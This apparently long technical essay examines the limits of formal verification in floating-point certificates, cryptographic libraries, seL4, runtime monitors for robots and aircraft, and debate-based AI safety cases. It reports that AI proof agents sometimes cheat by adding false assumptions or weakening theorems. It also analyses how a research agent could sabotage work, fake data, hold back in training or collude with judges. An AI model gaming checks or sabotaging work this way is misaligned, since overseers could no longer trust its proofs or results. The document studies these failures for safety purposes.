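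Mironov's remedy, the *snapping mechanism*, cuts off extreme values and rounds the noisy result to a coarser grid, which removes the revealing last digits. He proved that it is differentially private under mild assumptions, but it makes results less accurate. *PSI (Ψ)* (2016) describes a data-sharing system whose developers implemented snapping but, for this reason, did not make it the default.

Later methods mostly avoid this drawback. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) presents noise that takes only whole-number values, which a program can generate without floating-point arithmetic or loss of accuracy. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) describes new attacks on existing privacy libraries and a more general repair. The repair gives the same result as drawing exact real-valued noise, adding it, and then rounding. This rounding is safe because it uses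 no further information about the data.

### Interval and integer arithmetic

Jin and colleagues propose using interval arithmetic to compute a lower and an upper bound on the certified radius, and reporting only the lower one. They demonstrated the method only on linear classifiers. In tests on random ones, it reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero. The method protects the calculation of the certificate, but it covers the outputs of a deployed network only if the order of operations is known.

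Integers avoid the problem of order, because a sum of integers is the same in any order as long as no intermediate result is too large for the format. Jia and Rinard suggested restricting a network's weights and intermediate values to fixed steps larger than any possible rounding error, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the error completely. For networks whose weights take only two values, verifiers can be both sound and complete. But restricting a network changes it, so a proof about the original does not cover the restricted version. Jia and Rinard also noted that researchers knew much less about how to make such networks robust.

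### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of its mathematical description. The program specifies the number format and the order of operations, so a tool can reason about the rounding that will actually occur. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use:

$$\text{SoftSign}(x)=\frac{x}{1+|x|}.$$

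Over the real numbers, the function *x*/(1 + *x*) never decreases as *x* increases from 0. In 32-bit floating point, its computed value is 0.9375 at *x* = 15 but 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would not apply to a program that computes it this way.

Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms, which only waste time. The other ten, all from one tool, classified unsafe programs as safe. The tools solved 42% of the problems about single network layers, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. Progress has been uneven, with one tool, ESBMC, solving 162 problems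 in its 2024 version, 231 in 2025 (with ten wrong answers) and 114 in 2026 (with none).

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, keeps the mathematical description and adds an allowance for rounding. The method builds on a fast kind of certificate, which counts an answer as safe within ε whenever *m* > *L*ε. Here *m* is the top answer's lead over a competitor, and *L* limits how quickly that lead can change as the image changes. An existing certifier, which its developers had formally verified, makes this check in exact arithmetic.

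*L* usually overstates how quickly the lead can change, which makes the check cautious, but this caution does not always absorb the rounding errors. For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search at the usual values, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none. But when Murray altered the weights of three networks to amplify rounding errors, at least 24, 204 and 370 of their certificates for ordinary test images were false at the usual values.

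Murray's certifier therefore requires

$$\hat m > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where *m̂* is the lead that the machine computes and *E* limits the effect of rounding, both for the original image and for every image within ε. It rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found. The table shows the percentage of test images it certified on three ordinary networks in the 32-bit format. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in the 64-bit format to measure the rounding error more closely.

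| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

Each check takes a few milliseconds. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, did much worse when it ran in the 32-bit format. The network correctly classified and GPUPoly certified 90.46% of the MNIST images, but that share was at most 0.02% for each of four other networks.

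Murray evaluated only fully connected networks. The proof assumes standard rounding and does not cover chips that merge several operations into one or use their own methods. The certifier approved nothing in the 16-bit format, a serious limit because specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certificates come from a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

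## The unproved parts of formally verified code

Murray's Python program could in principle have its own proof. Researchers can prove that a program gives the result its specification requires on every possible input, and companies now do this for encryption code in phones, browsers and operating systems. But such a proof covers only part of the code that runs. The *verification boundary* separates code covered by machine-checked proofs from code that people trust without them. In 2026, a dispute over two cryptographic libraries drew attention to bugs outside that boundary and to incorrect specifications and proofs inside it.

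### From a standard to a running program

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, describe how they verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They rewrote a published standard as a formal specification in Lean, a proof assistant, and used software tools to translate a Rust program into Lean. AI agents then wrote most of the proofs that the translated program always does what the specification requires, and Lean checked every step. Separately, an ordinary compiler turns the same Rust program into processor instructions.

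One small function in their paper finds the remainder when *x* is divided by 3,329, without doing a division:

$$x-3329\cdot\left\lfloor\frac{1290168\,x}{2^{32}}\right\rfloor$$

The fraction 1290168/2³² is very slightly more than 1/3329. For *x* = 5,000, the part in brackets rounds down to 1, so the function returns 1,671. The theorem is that if *x* is less than 6,658, the function returns the exact remainder and no step overflows. The calling code has to keep *x* below that limit. If that code is also verified, its proof must show that it does. Otherwise, people have to trust that it does.

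Lean checks the proof, but Ho and colleagues list many things that people still have to trust, including the specification's faithfulness to the standard, the translation into Lean, the compiler, and the descriptions of what special processor instructions do. The proofs also do not cover secrets that leak through a program's running time. SymCrypt's developers look for those leaks with other tools.

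A proof may also cover too few ways of using the code. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a small library that reads data from a buffer. A test program opens the buffer, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it, and the proof shows that this program never crashes on any input up to 64 MB. But the library limits each read to the size of the whole buffer, not to the part that is left. If a buffer holds 100 bytes and a program asks for 64 bytes twice, the second read goes 28 bytes past the end.

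### What the seL4 proofs assume

The developers of seL4 have published an unusually clear account of their verification boundary. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. Its proofs show that the kernel's C code follows its specification, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they take for granted:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
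- About 1,200 lines of boot code have put the kernel into a proper starting state.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.

On some processors, a further proof covers the compiler's output, so users do not have to trust the compiler. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing leaks.

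Users can see from the list what else they have to check. Someone who adds a device that writes directly to memory, for example, knows that its driver needs a proof too. The developers also point out a weaker part of their argument. They had to work out by hand which conditions keep the kernel's own memory access safe, and the proof checker cannot detect whether they missed one.

### Bugs outside the boundary

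The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust, and hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to someone's public key. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in formally verified specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells security audits and described many of the bugs in a series of blog posts.

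One unverified part was a wrapper, code that connects a routine to the rest of a program. The verified routine for the encryption method AES-GCM correctly returns an error if someone has tampered with a message. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the wrapper crashed the program instead of passing the error on, so a single malformed message could shut down a service. The correct error handling was on the next line, but a developer had disabled it by turning it into a comment, and nobody has publicly explained why.

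In hpke-rs, the nonce for each message came from a 32-bit counter, which could count only to about 4.3 billion. Rust programs built for testing stop if such a counter overflows, but release builds normally omit this check to save time. The counter therefore went back to zero without warning, and the library began to reuse nonces. At 1,000 messages a second, the counter would run out after about 50 days. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

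Another bug was in the libcrux code that verifies signatures under ML-DSA, a new standard meant to resist quantum computers. The code must reject a signature if any of its numbers is too large. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) explains that a developer had doubled one constant. In the smallest version of the scheme, this raised the limit from 130,994 to 262,066. The signature format cannot store anything above 131,072, so this check never rejected a signature. A malicious signer could have produced signatures that libcrux accepted and other libraries rejected. Cryspen fixed the bug in March 2026.

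Cryspen had verified 27 modules of its ML-DSA code, mostly for arithmetic and encoding. It had not verified the main code for signing and checking signatures, so no proof could have revealed the doubled constant.

### Errors in the specifications and proofs

ML-KEM, a related standard for agreeing on a secret key, saves space by rounding numbers to *d* bits. To expand a stored value *y* again, a program has to round 3329*y*/2ᵈ to the nearest whole number. Computer division of whole numbers rounds down, so the program first adds half the divisor:

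$$\left\lfloor\frac{3329\,y+2^{d-1}}{2^d}\right\rfloor.$$

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* shows that the formal specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹ during decompression. Adding 1,664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With *d* = 1, the error turned a stored 0 into 832. The same specification also left out a conversion step during encryption.

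The Rust code was correct in both places, but the specification gave different answers. No valid proof could therefore have shown that the code met the specification, although Symbolic Software argues that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct by the wrong definition. Trying to finish the proof would probably have exposed the mistake in the specification. It remained because the build settings made the proof checker accept the connection between code and specification without checking it.

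The third error concerned AVX2, a set of instructions with which Intel processors handle many numbers at once. A proof tool has no built-in definitions of these instructions, so the developers had to write their own. Their definition of multiplication computed *x* times *x* instead of *x* times *y*. They had hidden this definition from the automatic solver, probably to make the proofs run faster, and instead given it a few statements about multiplication, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero. These statements were *axioms*, meaning that the solver accepted them although nobody had proved them.

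Kobeissi concludes that this makes the AVX2 proofs unsound. The practical damage is harder to judge. The axioms describe multiplication correctly, so proofs that used only the axioms may have reached true conclusions. But the axioms contradict the definition, so a proof that used both could prove any statement, including a false one. The processor multiplies correctly, so the mistake did not affect the running program.

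Ho and colleagues also had to describe processor instructions for SymCrypt. They wrote 122 of their 133 descriptions as ordinary Rust functions, so they could run them and compare the results with real hardware. The other 11 are axioms. Comparing Cryspen's definition with hardware on the numbers 2 and 3 would have exposed its error, because it gives 4 instead of 6.

The fourth error was a false statement in a proof about unpacking 12-bit numbers. These range from 0 to 4,095, but according to the statement each would fit into a single bit. Checking the proof should have exposed the error, but the developers had listed the module as slow to verify, and the default settings accepted slow modules without checking their proofs. Symbolic Software found no automated script that changed this setting. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as verified, while a comment in the source file marked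 it "Lax", meaning that the tool had not fully checked it.

### Shortcuts and copying mistakes

Most of the wrong values look like copying mistakes, since squaring a number or doubling a limit saved no time. Cohn's swap of two names in the model of the Viper chip saved none either. The mistakes went unnoticed because developers skipped slow proofs to build the library faster and assumed some statements as axioms to avoid the work of proving them.

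Optimising for different processors also created code that the proofs did not cover. Some ARM processors have an instruction that speeds up the SHA-3 hash function. Cryspen wrote an unverified substitute for the others, and it contained a mistake. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different signing keys from the same starting value on two kinds of ARM computer.

Developers made at least one change for convenience. Cryspen uses a tool called Eurydice to translate Rust into C, and a bug in Eurydice prevented developers from writing loops that exit early. They therefore rewrote the loop that decodes part of an ML-DSA signature, and the new version lacked a required check. Symbolic Software thinks the rewrite made the missing check harder to spot but acknowledges that the earlier version may have had the same flaw.

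The wrapper and the counter never had a guarantee, although a customer who heard that the library was "formally verified" might have thought they did. The documentation did claim a guarantee for the modules with unchecked proofs, but nobody had established it. The known errors were not in the running code, so that guarantee is unproved rather than refuted.

### Cryspen's reply

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen on 12 February that libcrux contains both verified and unverified code and that the repository documents what the company has proved about each module. Users also have to trust the compiler, the proof tools and the libraries that provide special processor instructions. He took personal responsibility for the faulty ARM substitute, which had never run on the machines he used for testing. He noted that libcrux was still a pre-release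 library and advised people to talk to the developers before using it. The company had begun to make its documentation more precise that week.

His main evidence was HACL\*, an older library that he helped develop and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified code, from which they generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The library also has 1,800 lines of unverified C for tasks such as handling differences between processors. In nine years of use, most of its bugs turned up in this unverified part. Twice, the developers found an error in a specification and had to change the code and the proofs. Verification had not caught those errors because the proofs only showed that the code matched the faulty specification.

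Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. All the bugs known at the time were outside the boundary. On the same day, Symbolic Software published the two errors in the ML-KEM specification and the false statement about 12-bit numbers. It added the AVX2 error a week later. Kobeissi first submitted the paper on 5 February and last revised it on 25 June, so Bhargavan's reply does not address the paper's current claims.

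Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "verified code" means. If it means the Rust program, none of the four errors inside the boundary contradicts Bhargavan, because they were all in specifications or proofs. But users rely on the proofs as evidence that the program is correct, and a proof that nobody has checked doesn't provide that evidence. Symbolic Software also uses the term loosely, describing a module as verified code and then showing that the tools had never verified it.

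The two sides also give conflicting accounts of how Cryspen checks its proofs. Bhargavan wrote that the project must re-verify all its code before accepting any change. That is hard to reconcile with build settings that accept slow modules without checking them, unless he meant only the modules that the default settings check.

There is also no agreed view of how serious the bugs were. The reply did not rate them individually. It mentioned the ARM substitute and a bug in another wrapper, but not the counter bug in hpke-rs, which RustSec rated critical. Few programs would send 4.3 billion messages with the same key, but one that did could expose its messages.

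In May 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41337* (2026) reported that the AVX2 code for checking ML-DSA signatures could accept an invalid signature made for a malicious key. The flaw was in running code, but the report does not say whether Cryspen had listed the affected function as verified. If Cryspen had, the flaw would be a stronger counterexample to Bhargavan's statement than any of the four earlier errors.

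Kobeissi has since criticised the translation itself in *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026). The paper presents programs for which Cryspen's tool, hax, produces a model that differs from the Rust code or leaves out something important. It acknowledges that hax does what it promises for simple code with bounded loops and precise specifications.

### Amazon's library and an earlier study

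Kobeissi compared Cryspen's libraries with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but the developers managed them differently. Kobeissi looked at how systematically each project's developers documented their assumptions, whether they ran their proofs automatically and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered.

AWS tells users that it has verified only some of the library's algorithms, only on certain platforms and in some cases only for certain input lengths. Ho and colleagues report that the ML-KEM proofs show that the core assembly routines compute the right results, but for the C code they show only that it uses memory safely and that its integer arithmetic does not overflow. s2n-bignum, Amazon's verified arithmetic library, has a document that lists the assumptions behind its proofs and what could go wrong if each one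 failed. mlkem-native, which supplies Amazon's ML-KEM code, has a similar document.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied verified distributed systems, which run across several computers. They traced the bugs they found to false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. The study did not involve Cryspen, so this evidence that unverified connecting code causes bugs does not depend on a competitor's claims.

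### What verification achieved

Proofs do remove bugs from the code they cover. seL4's developers cite an independent study of C compilers that found errors in the optimising stages of every compiler tested except CompCert, which has a proof of correctness.

Apple reported in May 2026 that verification had exposed a missing step in an early version of its ML-DSA code. In rare cases, the code could have produced wrong results that the existing tests would not have caught. Apple also found and repaired an error in someone else's proof. Apple's own guarantee assumes that the compiler is correct and does not cover every message length for ML-DSA.

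Ho and colleagues found a dangerous bug in a Rust implementation of FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on a key. A function was supposed to return 255 if two lists of numbers were identical and 0 otherwise. It shifted an intermediate result by 8 bits instead of 16, so it could also return 255 for lists that differed in nearly every bit. The program could then have returned a value that depended on a secret when it should have rejected the message. They also found a bug in SymCrypt's SHA-3 code. The SymCrypt team discovered the same bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

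AI has made such proofs much cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimate that they cost a few dollars per line of Rust. Their agents still sometimes try to cheat by adding a false assumption or weakening the theorem, so the agents need human approval to change the specifications, the axioms or the program during proof work.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents a system that wrote the proofs for existing cryptographic code in 11.4 hours for $467. The system also checks whether the AI has removed something it was supposed to prove or edited a protected file. Users still have to supply the main specifications and a set of trusted axioms. The proofs cover the library's portable code but not its faster versions for processors that can handle several numbers at once.

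## Checking a proof's assumptions on the built system

When a proof's assumptions are published, as seL4's are, users know what to check but still have to do the checking. Engineers can eliminate some assumptions by proving them. They can't prove that a valve will open when it should, but they can test that assumption before the system runs and use a program to watch for violations while it runs.

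### Proving what the compiler did

The original seL4 proof ended at the C code. A compiler turns that code into a *binary*, the instructions that the processor runs, and a compiler bug could have broken any property proved about the C code. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein first tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. They found the result unsatisfactory because the seL4 and CompCert proofs use separate formal definitions of C, which might differ where operating systems deliberately break some of the language's rules.

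They therefore used the ordinary compiler gcc and checked its output. Software translates both the binary and the mathematical description of the C code used in the seL4 proofs into graphs of simple steps, such as additions and memory accesses. Automatic solvers then try to prove, for each function, that the two versions give the same results for the same inputs. For most loops, the software looks for points where the two versions correspond and proves by induction that they continue to match. If the proof for a function succeeds, everything proved about the C function also holds for its binary version. This is true even if the seL4 developers misunderstood the C standard, as long as the binary matches their understanding of it.

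The outcome depended on how aggressively gcc optimised the code.

| | Optimisation level 1 | Optimisation level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof attempt failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

seL4 normally used level 2, and level 1 made system calls 15–20% slower. The faster setting is therefore a shortcut that leaves the translation of many functions unproved. It does not refute anything, because most of the 18 failures occurred when the software could not line up loops that gcc had rearranged. At level 1, most of the abandoned functions control hardware directly, and the original proof had not covered them either.

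Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs, but they found a gap in the earlier proof. A C compiler may assume that a program never uses the same memory address for two incompatible types of data, and may reorder steps based on that assumption. seL4 breaks this rule when it reuses memory, which the earlier proof had not specifically addressed. The researchers added the missing conditions, and the old proof still worked with almost no changes. They had to exempt one function from these conditions, but its binary proof showed that the compiler had translated it correctly.

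Even with binary verification, seL4's proof still depends on other assumptions, such as those about hardware. Binary verification is not available for every configuration of seL4, although Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* reports a later version for 64-bit RISC-V processors. The developers of seL4 say nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since they completed the first proof in 2009. They have found small defects in each unverified area, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

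### Deriving a check from a proof

The most doubtful assumptions about a moving machine often concern physics. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, present a way to turn a safety proof into a check that a program can run at every control step. Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let *x* be the amount of water in the tank, *m* the maximum, *f* the flow that the controller chooses (negative when the tank drains), and ε the longest time between two decisions. In the model, the controller may choose any flow that satisfies

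$$-1\le f\le\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},$$

and the water level then changes at exactly that rate. If the tank has room for two more litres and the controller decides at least every four seconds, it may add at most half a litre per second. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the tank in the model never overflows.

A real tank may have a faulty valve, and its control program may differ from the model. ModelPlex therefore checks whether the model could have produced what just happened. Let *x* and *x*⁺ be two successive measurements and *t* the time between them. If at least one run of the model leads from *x* to *x*⁺ in time *t*, the step was safe, because the safety proof covers every run. Checking only that the water is below the maximum would detect a problem too late, after the tank had overflowed.

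Searching for such a run during operation would take too long, since the program would have to try the controller's possible choices and solve equations of motion. A theorem prover therefore does this work in advance. It rewrites the question step by step into simple arithmetic and proves that any measurements that satisfy the arithmetic fit the model. For the tank, the result is the limit on *f* above together with

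$$x^+=x+ft,\qquad x\ge0,\qquad x^+\ge0,\qquad 0\le t\le\varepsilon.$$

The running program only has to insert its measurements. Real measurements will almost never satisfy the first equation exactly, so a practical check needs some tolerance.

ModelPlex uses this method to generate three checks:

- The *controller monitor* checks each command before the machine carries it out. If the command is outside the proved limits, a fallback controller replaces it.
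- The *model monitor* compares the measured result with the model. If they disagree, the safety proof no longer applies and the fallback takes over, but the machine may already be in danger.
- The *prediction monitor* checks whether the machine would stay safe until the next decision even if its motion differed from the model by a stated amount. If not, the fallback takes over early.

Engineers have to give the prediction monitor a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model between two measurements. Without this limit, no check can guarantee safety, because anything could happen before the next measurement. If the model monitor often fails, engineers should revise the model.

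Bloomfield and Rushby recommend similar runtime guards when engineers have only weak evidence that a component is safe, as with many AI systems. A guard may need only a few outside measurements. For instance, operators can monitor a nuclear reactor's core through a few readings, such as temperature and pressure.

### Why the fallback needs a proof

When a monitor rejects a command, a fallback has to control the machine instead. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) requires the fallback's command to pass the controller monitor in every state that the safety proof allows. Otherwise, the monitor might reject a command when the fallback cannot keep the machine safe either. The simulated robot arm with a learned safe set had this problem at the 2% margin, where most attempted aborts failed.

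The proof also determines how early the fallback must act. In the main example for VeriPhy, a robot drives towards an obstacle at up to 25 cm per second and makes a decision at least every 0.22 seconds. It may cover 5.5 cm before its next decision, so it must stop if the obstacle is closer than that. (The measured distance already allows for braking.)

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues built a fallback for the aircraft system ACAS X. It lets ACAS X advise the pilot freely until the last moment when a provably safe manoeuvre is still available. They tested it in simulations that began from states where an early version of ACAS X gave dangerous advice even though safe advice existed. When the sensors behaved as the proof assumed, the fallback prevented every near collision.

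The researchers then added sensor noise that the proof did not allow for. During a close approach, the measured distance to the other aircraft could jump from 50 to 800 feet. If the fallback cannot find a provably safe manoeuvre, it chooses the one with the largest worst-case vertical separation according to its model. In the simulations, ACAS X had near collisions in about 90% of these encounters without the fallback and about 45% with it. The fallback still helped when its guarantee no longer held, but only the simulations support that claim.

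### From the check to machine code

The formulas that ModelPlex derives use real numbers, but a robot needs a program that can evaluate them. VeriPhy generates this program from a *hybrid model*, which combines the controller's decisions with equations of motion. Users supply the model, its safety proof and an unverified controller. The generated program supervises the controller, and a compiler with its own proof of correctness turns the program into machine code.

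The program uses interval arithmetic with 32-bit integers, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. It uses the fallback unless a command definitely passes. VeriPhy also replaces the exact equation of motion with the weaker condition that the safety proof needs, so the robot can deviate from the model's predicted position as long as it has enough room until its next decision.

Proofs connect all these stages, so the safety guarantee covers the machine code. But if the physical check fails, the program hands control to user-written code and the guarantee ends. Bohrer and colleagues also assume that the sensor and motor drivers work correctly and that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the supervisor's memory. The proofs rely on an unverified arithmetic solver and on some definitions that the researchers translated by hand from one proof assistant to another.

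### What statistical tests can establish

Some assumptions concern probabilities, such as the assumption that errors are independent. A single measurement usually cannot show that such an assumption is false, so engineers have to examine many. A test can reveal a violation, as the privacy audits of shuffled training did, but a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

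$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent encounters is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A test of 1.5 million encounters without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about two in a million. Bak and Tran's simulations of the ACAS Xu networks included many batches of this size with no near collisions, although the networks could cause them.

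The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Kouskoulas and colleagues tested their fallback on 500,000 encounters modelled on ordinary US air traffic. The probability of a near collision was 0.0169% with ACAS X alone and 0.0163% with the fallback, a difference that might be due to chance. The fallback had halved near collisions in states that researchers found by comparing the system's advice with proved safety conditions, but ordinary encounters rarely reach those states.

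### What two safety standards require

DO-333, published in 2011, explains how aircraft developers can use formal methods as evidence under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Developers must justify that each analysis method is sound, and must describe and justify all the assumptions behind an analysis, such as those about the target computer or the range of the data. An unexplained assumption that a value fits into 16 bits, like the one on Ariane 5, would not meet this requirement.

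If developers want to use a proof about source code in place of some tests of the compiled program, DO-333 requires them to show that the proven property holds after compilation. Binary verification is one way to do this. DO-333 still requires some tests on the target hardware.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, also covers what happens after release. It requires a safety case and uses *safety performance indicators*, which compare measurements with thresholds, to check whether the safety case's claims and assumptions remain true. Suppose a safety case assumes that a car fails to detect a pedestrian in time in at most one in a million encounters. If road records show a higher rate, the assumption is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to correct the car or the safety case.

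The standard does not set a general pass mark for such measurements, so much depends on the indicators and thresholds the developer chooses. Rare events are also hard to measure. In this example, the developer would need about three million encounters without a failure to support the assumption with 95% confidence. Unlike a ModelPlex monitor, such an indicator cannot stop a single car from making a dangerous move, but it can reveal a problem that appears only across many journeys.

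### Computation, caution and false alarms

Runtime checks can require little computation. For four of Mitsch and Platzer's case studies, the newer version of their software generated controller monitors of 12 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations each. Generating each monitor took 0.3 to 23.4 seconds with the faster of two methods. Checks on physical behaviour can be much larger. An older version of the software produced one with 19,850 operations.

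The safety proof takes more human work. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) proved that a vehicle in their model obeys the speed limit at each point on its route and can always reach the next point. The two proofs required 868 manual steps. Engineers can reuse the proofs for vehicles with different brakes or reaction times if the vehicles move in roughly the same way.

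The researchers then used VeriPhy to monitor a simulated car on three courses, with a tolerance of one metre. The table shows how often the checks failed for three versions of their better steering controller.

| Course | Average speed (m/s) | Controller check failed | Physical check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 6.3–12.6 | 0.1–0.2% | 8–14% |
| Tight turns | 4.0–4.7 | 1.0–4.7% | 4–11% |
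| Wide, fast curves | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |

The car never violated the safety conditions. The physical check's failures were false alarms in that no accident followed, but they correctly showed that the car was not moving as modeled. Bohrer and colleagues' statement that the formal guarantees apply most of the time is true of this controller on the first two courses, but not on the fast one, where the guarantee was missing about two-thirds of the time. A larger tolerance would cause fewer alarms, but the proof would then allow the car to stray further from its route.

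## AI safety arguments that rest on theorems

A runtime monitor compares a machine with a mathematical model, and nobody has such a model for most of what a large AI system does. Developers of today's most capable systems therefore base their safety arguments mainly on tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, relies on threat models, capability assessments and tests by outside organisations.

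Proposals with formal guarantees are still sketches. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, outlined an argument that would rest mainly on theory about training rather than on test results. They did not think anyone could yet make the argument strong.

### Debate between ideal players

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check. One AI gives an answer and defends it, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who won. Training rewards the winner. The debaters break a disputed claim into smaller ones and pursue only one at a time, so the judge only has to settle one small question. In a debate about a large program, that question might be which version of a library is installed.

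The case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Let *x* be the question, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ the defender's arguments, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ the critic's replies and *v* the judge's verdict. The defender can win with the answer *y* if

$$\exists p_1\,\forall r_1\,\exists p_2\,\forall r_2\cdots\exists p_n\,\forall r_n:\; v(x,p_1,r_1,\dots,p_n,r_n)=y.$$

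In words, the defender has an opening argument that leaves it with a good next argument whatever the critic replies, and so on until the judge accepts *y*. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE this way. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take far too long. But the players in the theorem have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning argument.

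### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. Suppose *x* is the product of two very large prime numbers, and the defender claims that *x* is prime. The defender divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows *x* is not prime, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. The critic has to guess an interval, which the defender then divides again, and the critic would have to guess right hundreds of times in a row to expose the flaw. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

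*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. The defender, Alice, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but the critic, Bob, only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If neither player knows which of ten claims is false, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice cannot find an estimate that is far off, so she gets almost no reward.

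Bob can provably keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low with computing power comparable to hers. However, the formula for the size of Bob's program includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of claims in each round. That factor is about a billion for ten claims, so the result is useful only if each round has very few claims.

An honest Alice can always win if she knows the answers and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some modest ρ. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, because a few faulty studies would not change the majority. A long mathematical proof is not stable, because one wrong step can invalidate it.

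An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into its main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error. A safety case that cited that preprint would have relied on a faulty theorem.

### Four claims about a research agent

Buhl and colleagues applied prover-estimator debate to an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a research paper, and is then reset. The main danger they consider is that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by faking data. Their safety argument has four claims.

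| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible | A proof that good players exist, and signs that training has levelled off | Nobody can show that the agent is not holding back |
| An agent that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of human judges | Nobody knows how often judges make systematic errors or whether stability holds |
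| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training, with debates about the agent's actions | The developer has to show that updates are frequent enough |
| The agent cannot cause a disaster with so few errors | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The agent might spread sabotage over many runs |

The claims depend on the debate rules defeating obfuscated arguments and on the judges rewarding correct answers reliably enough. In practice, an AI model would imitate the human judges, so it must do this accurately and not collude with the agent.

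The developer also needs an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the agent has not avoided strategies that would have earned a high reward. For example, a model that never tries a particular honest counterargument will never learn to use it. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to obtain this guarantee and called this a major gap.

Finally, the setting must be "low-stakes", meaning that a few bad actions can cause only minor damage. If one mistake could be catastrophic, the last two claims fail, because retraining the agent afterwards would come too late.

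### Trained models instead of ideal players

The theorems describe players who choose their best strategy, but a developer trains neural networks by adjusting them in small steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good Bob exists by describing a procedure that would construct him. Each step needs the true answers, and they point out that the procedure "cannot be run". Training might still find a good Bob, but the theorem does not show that it will.

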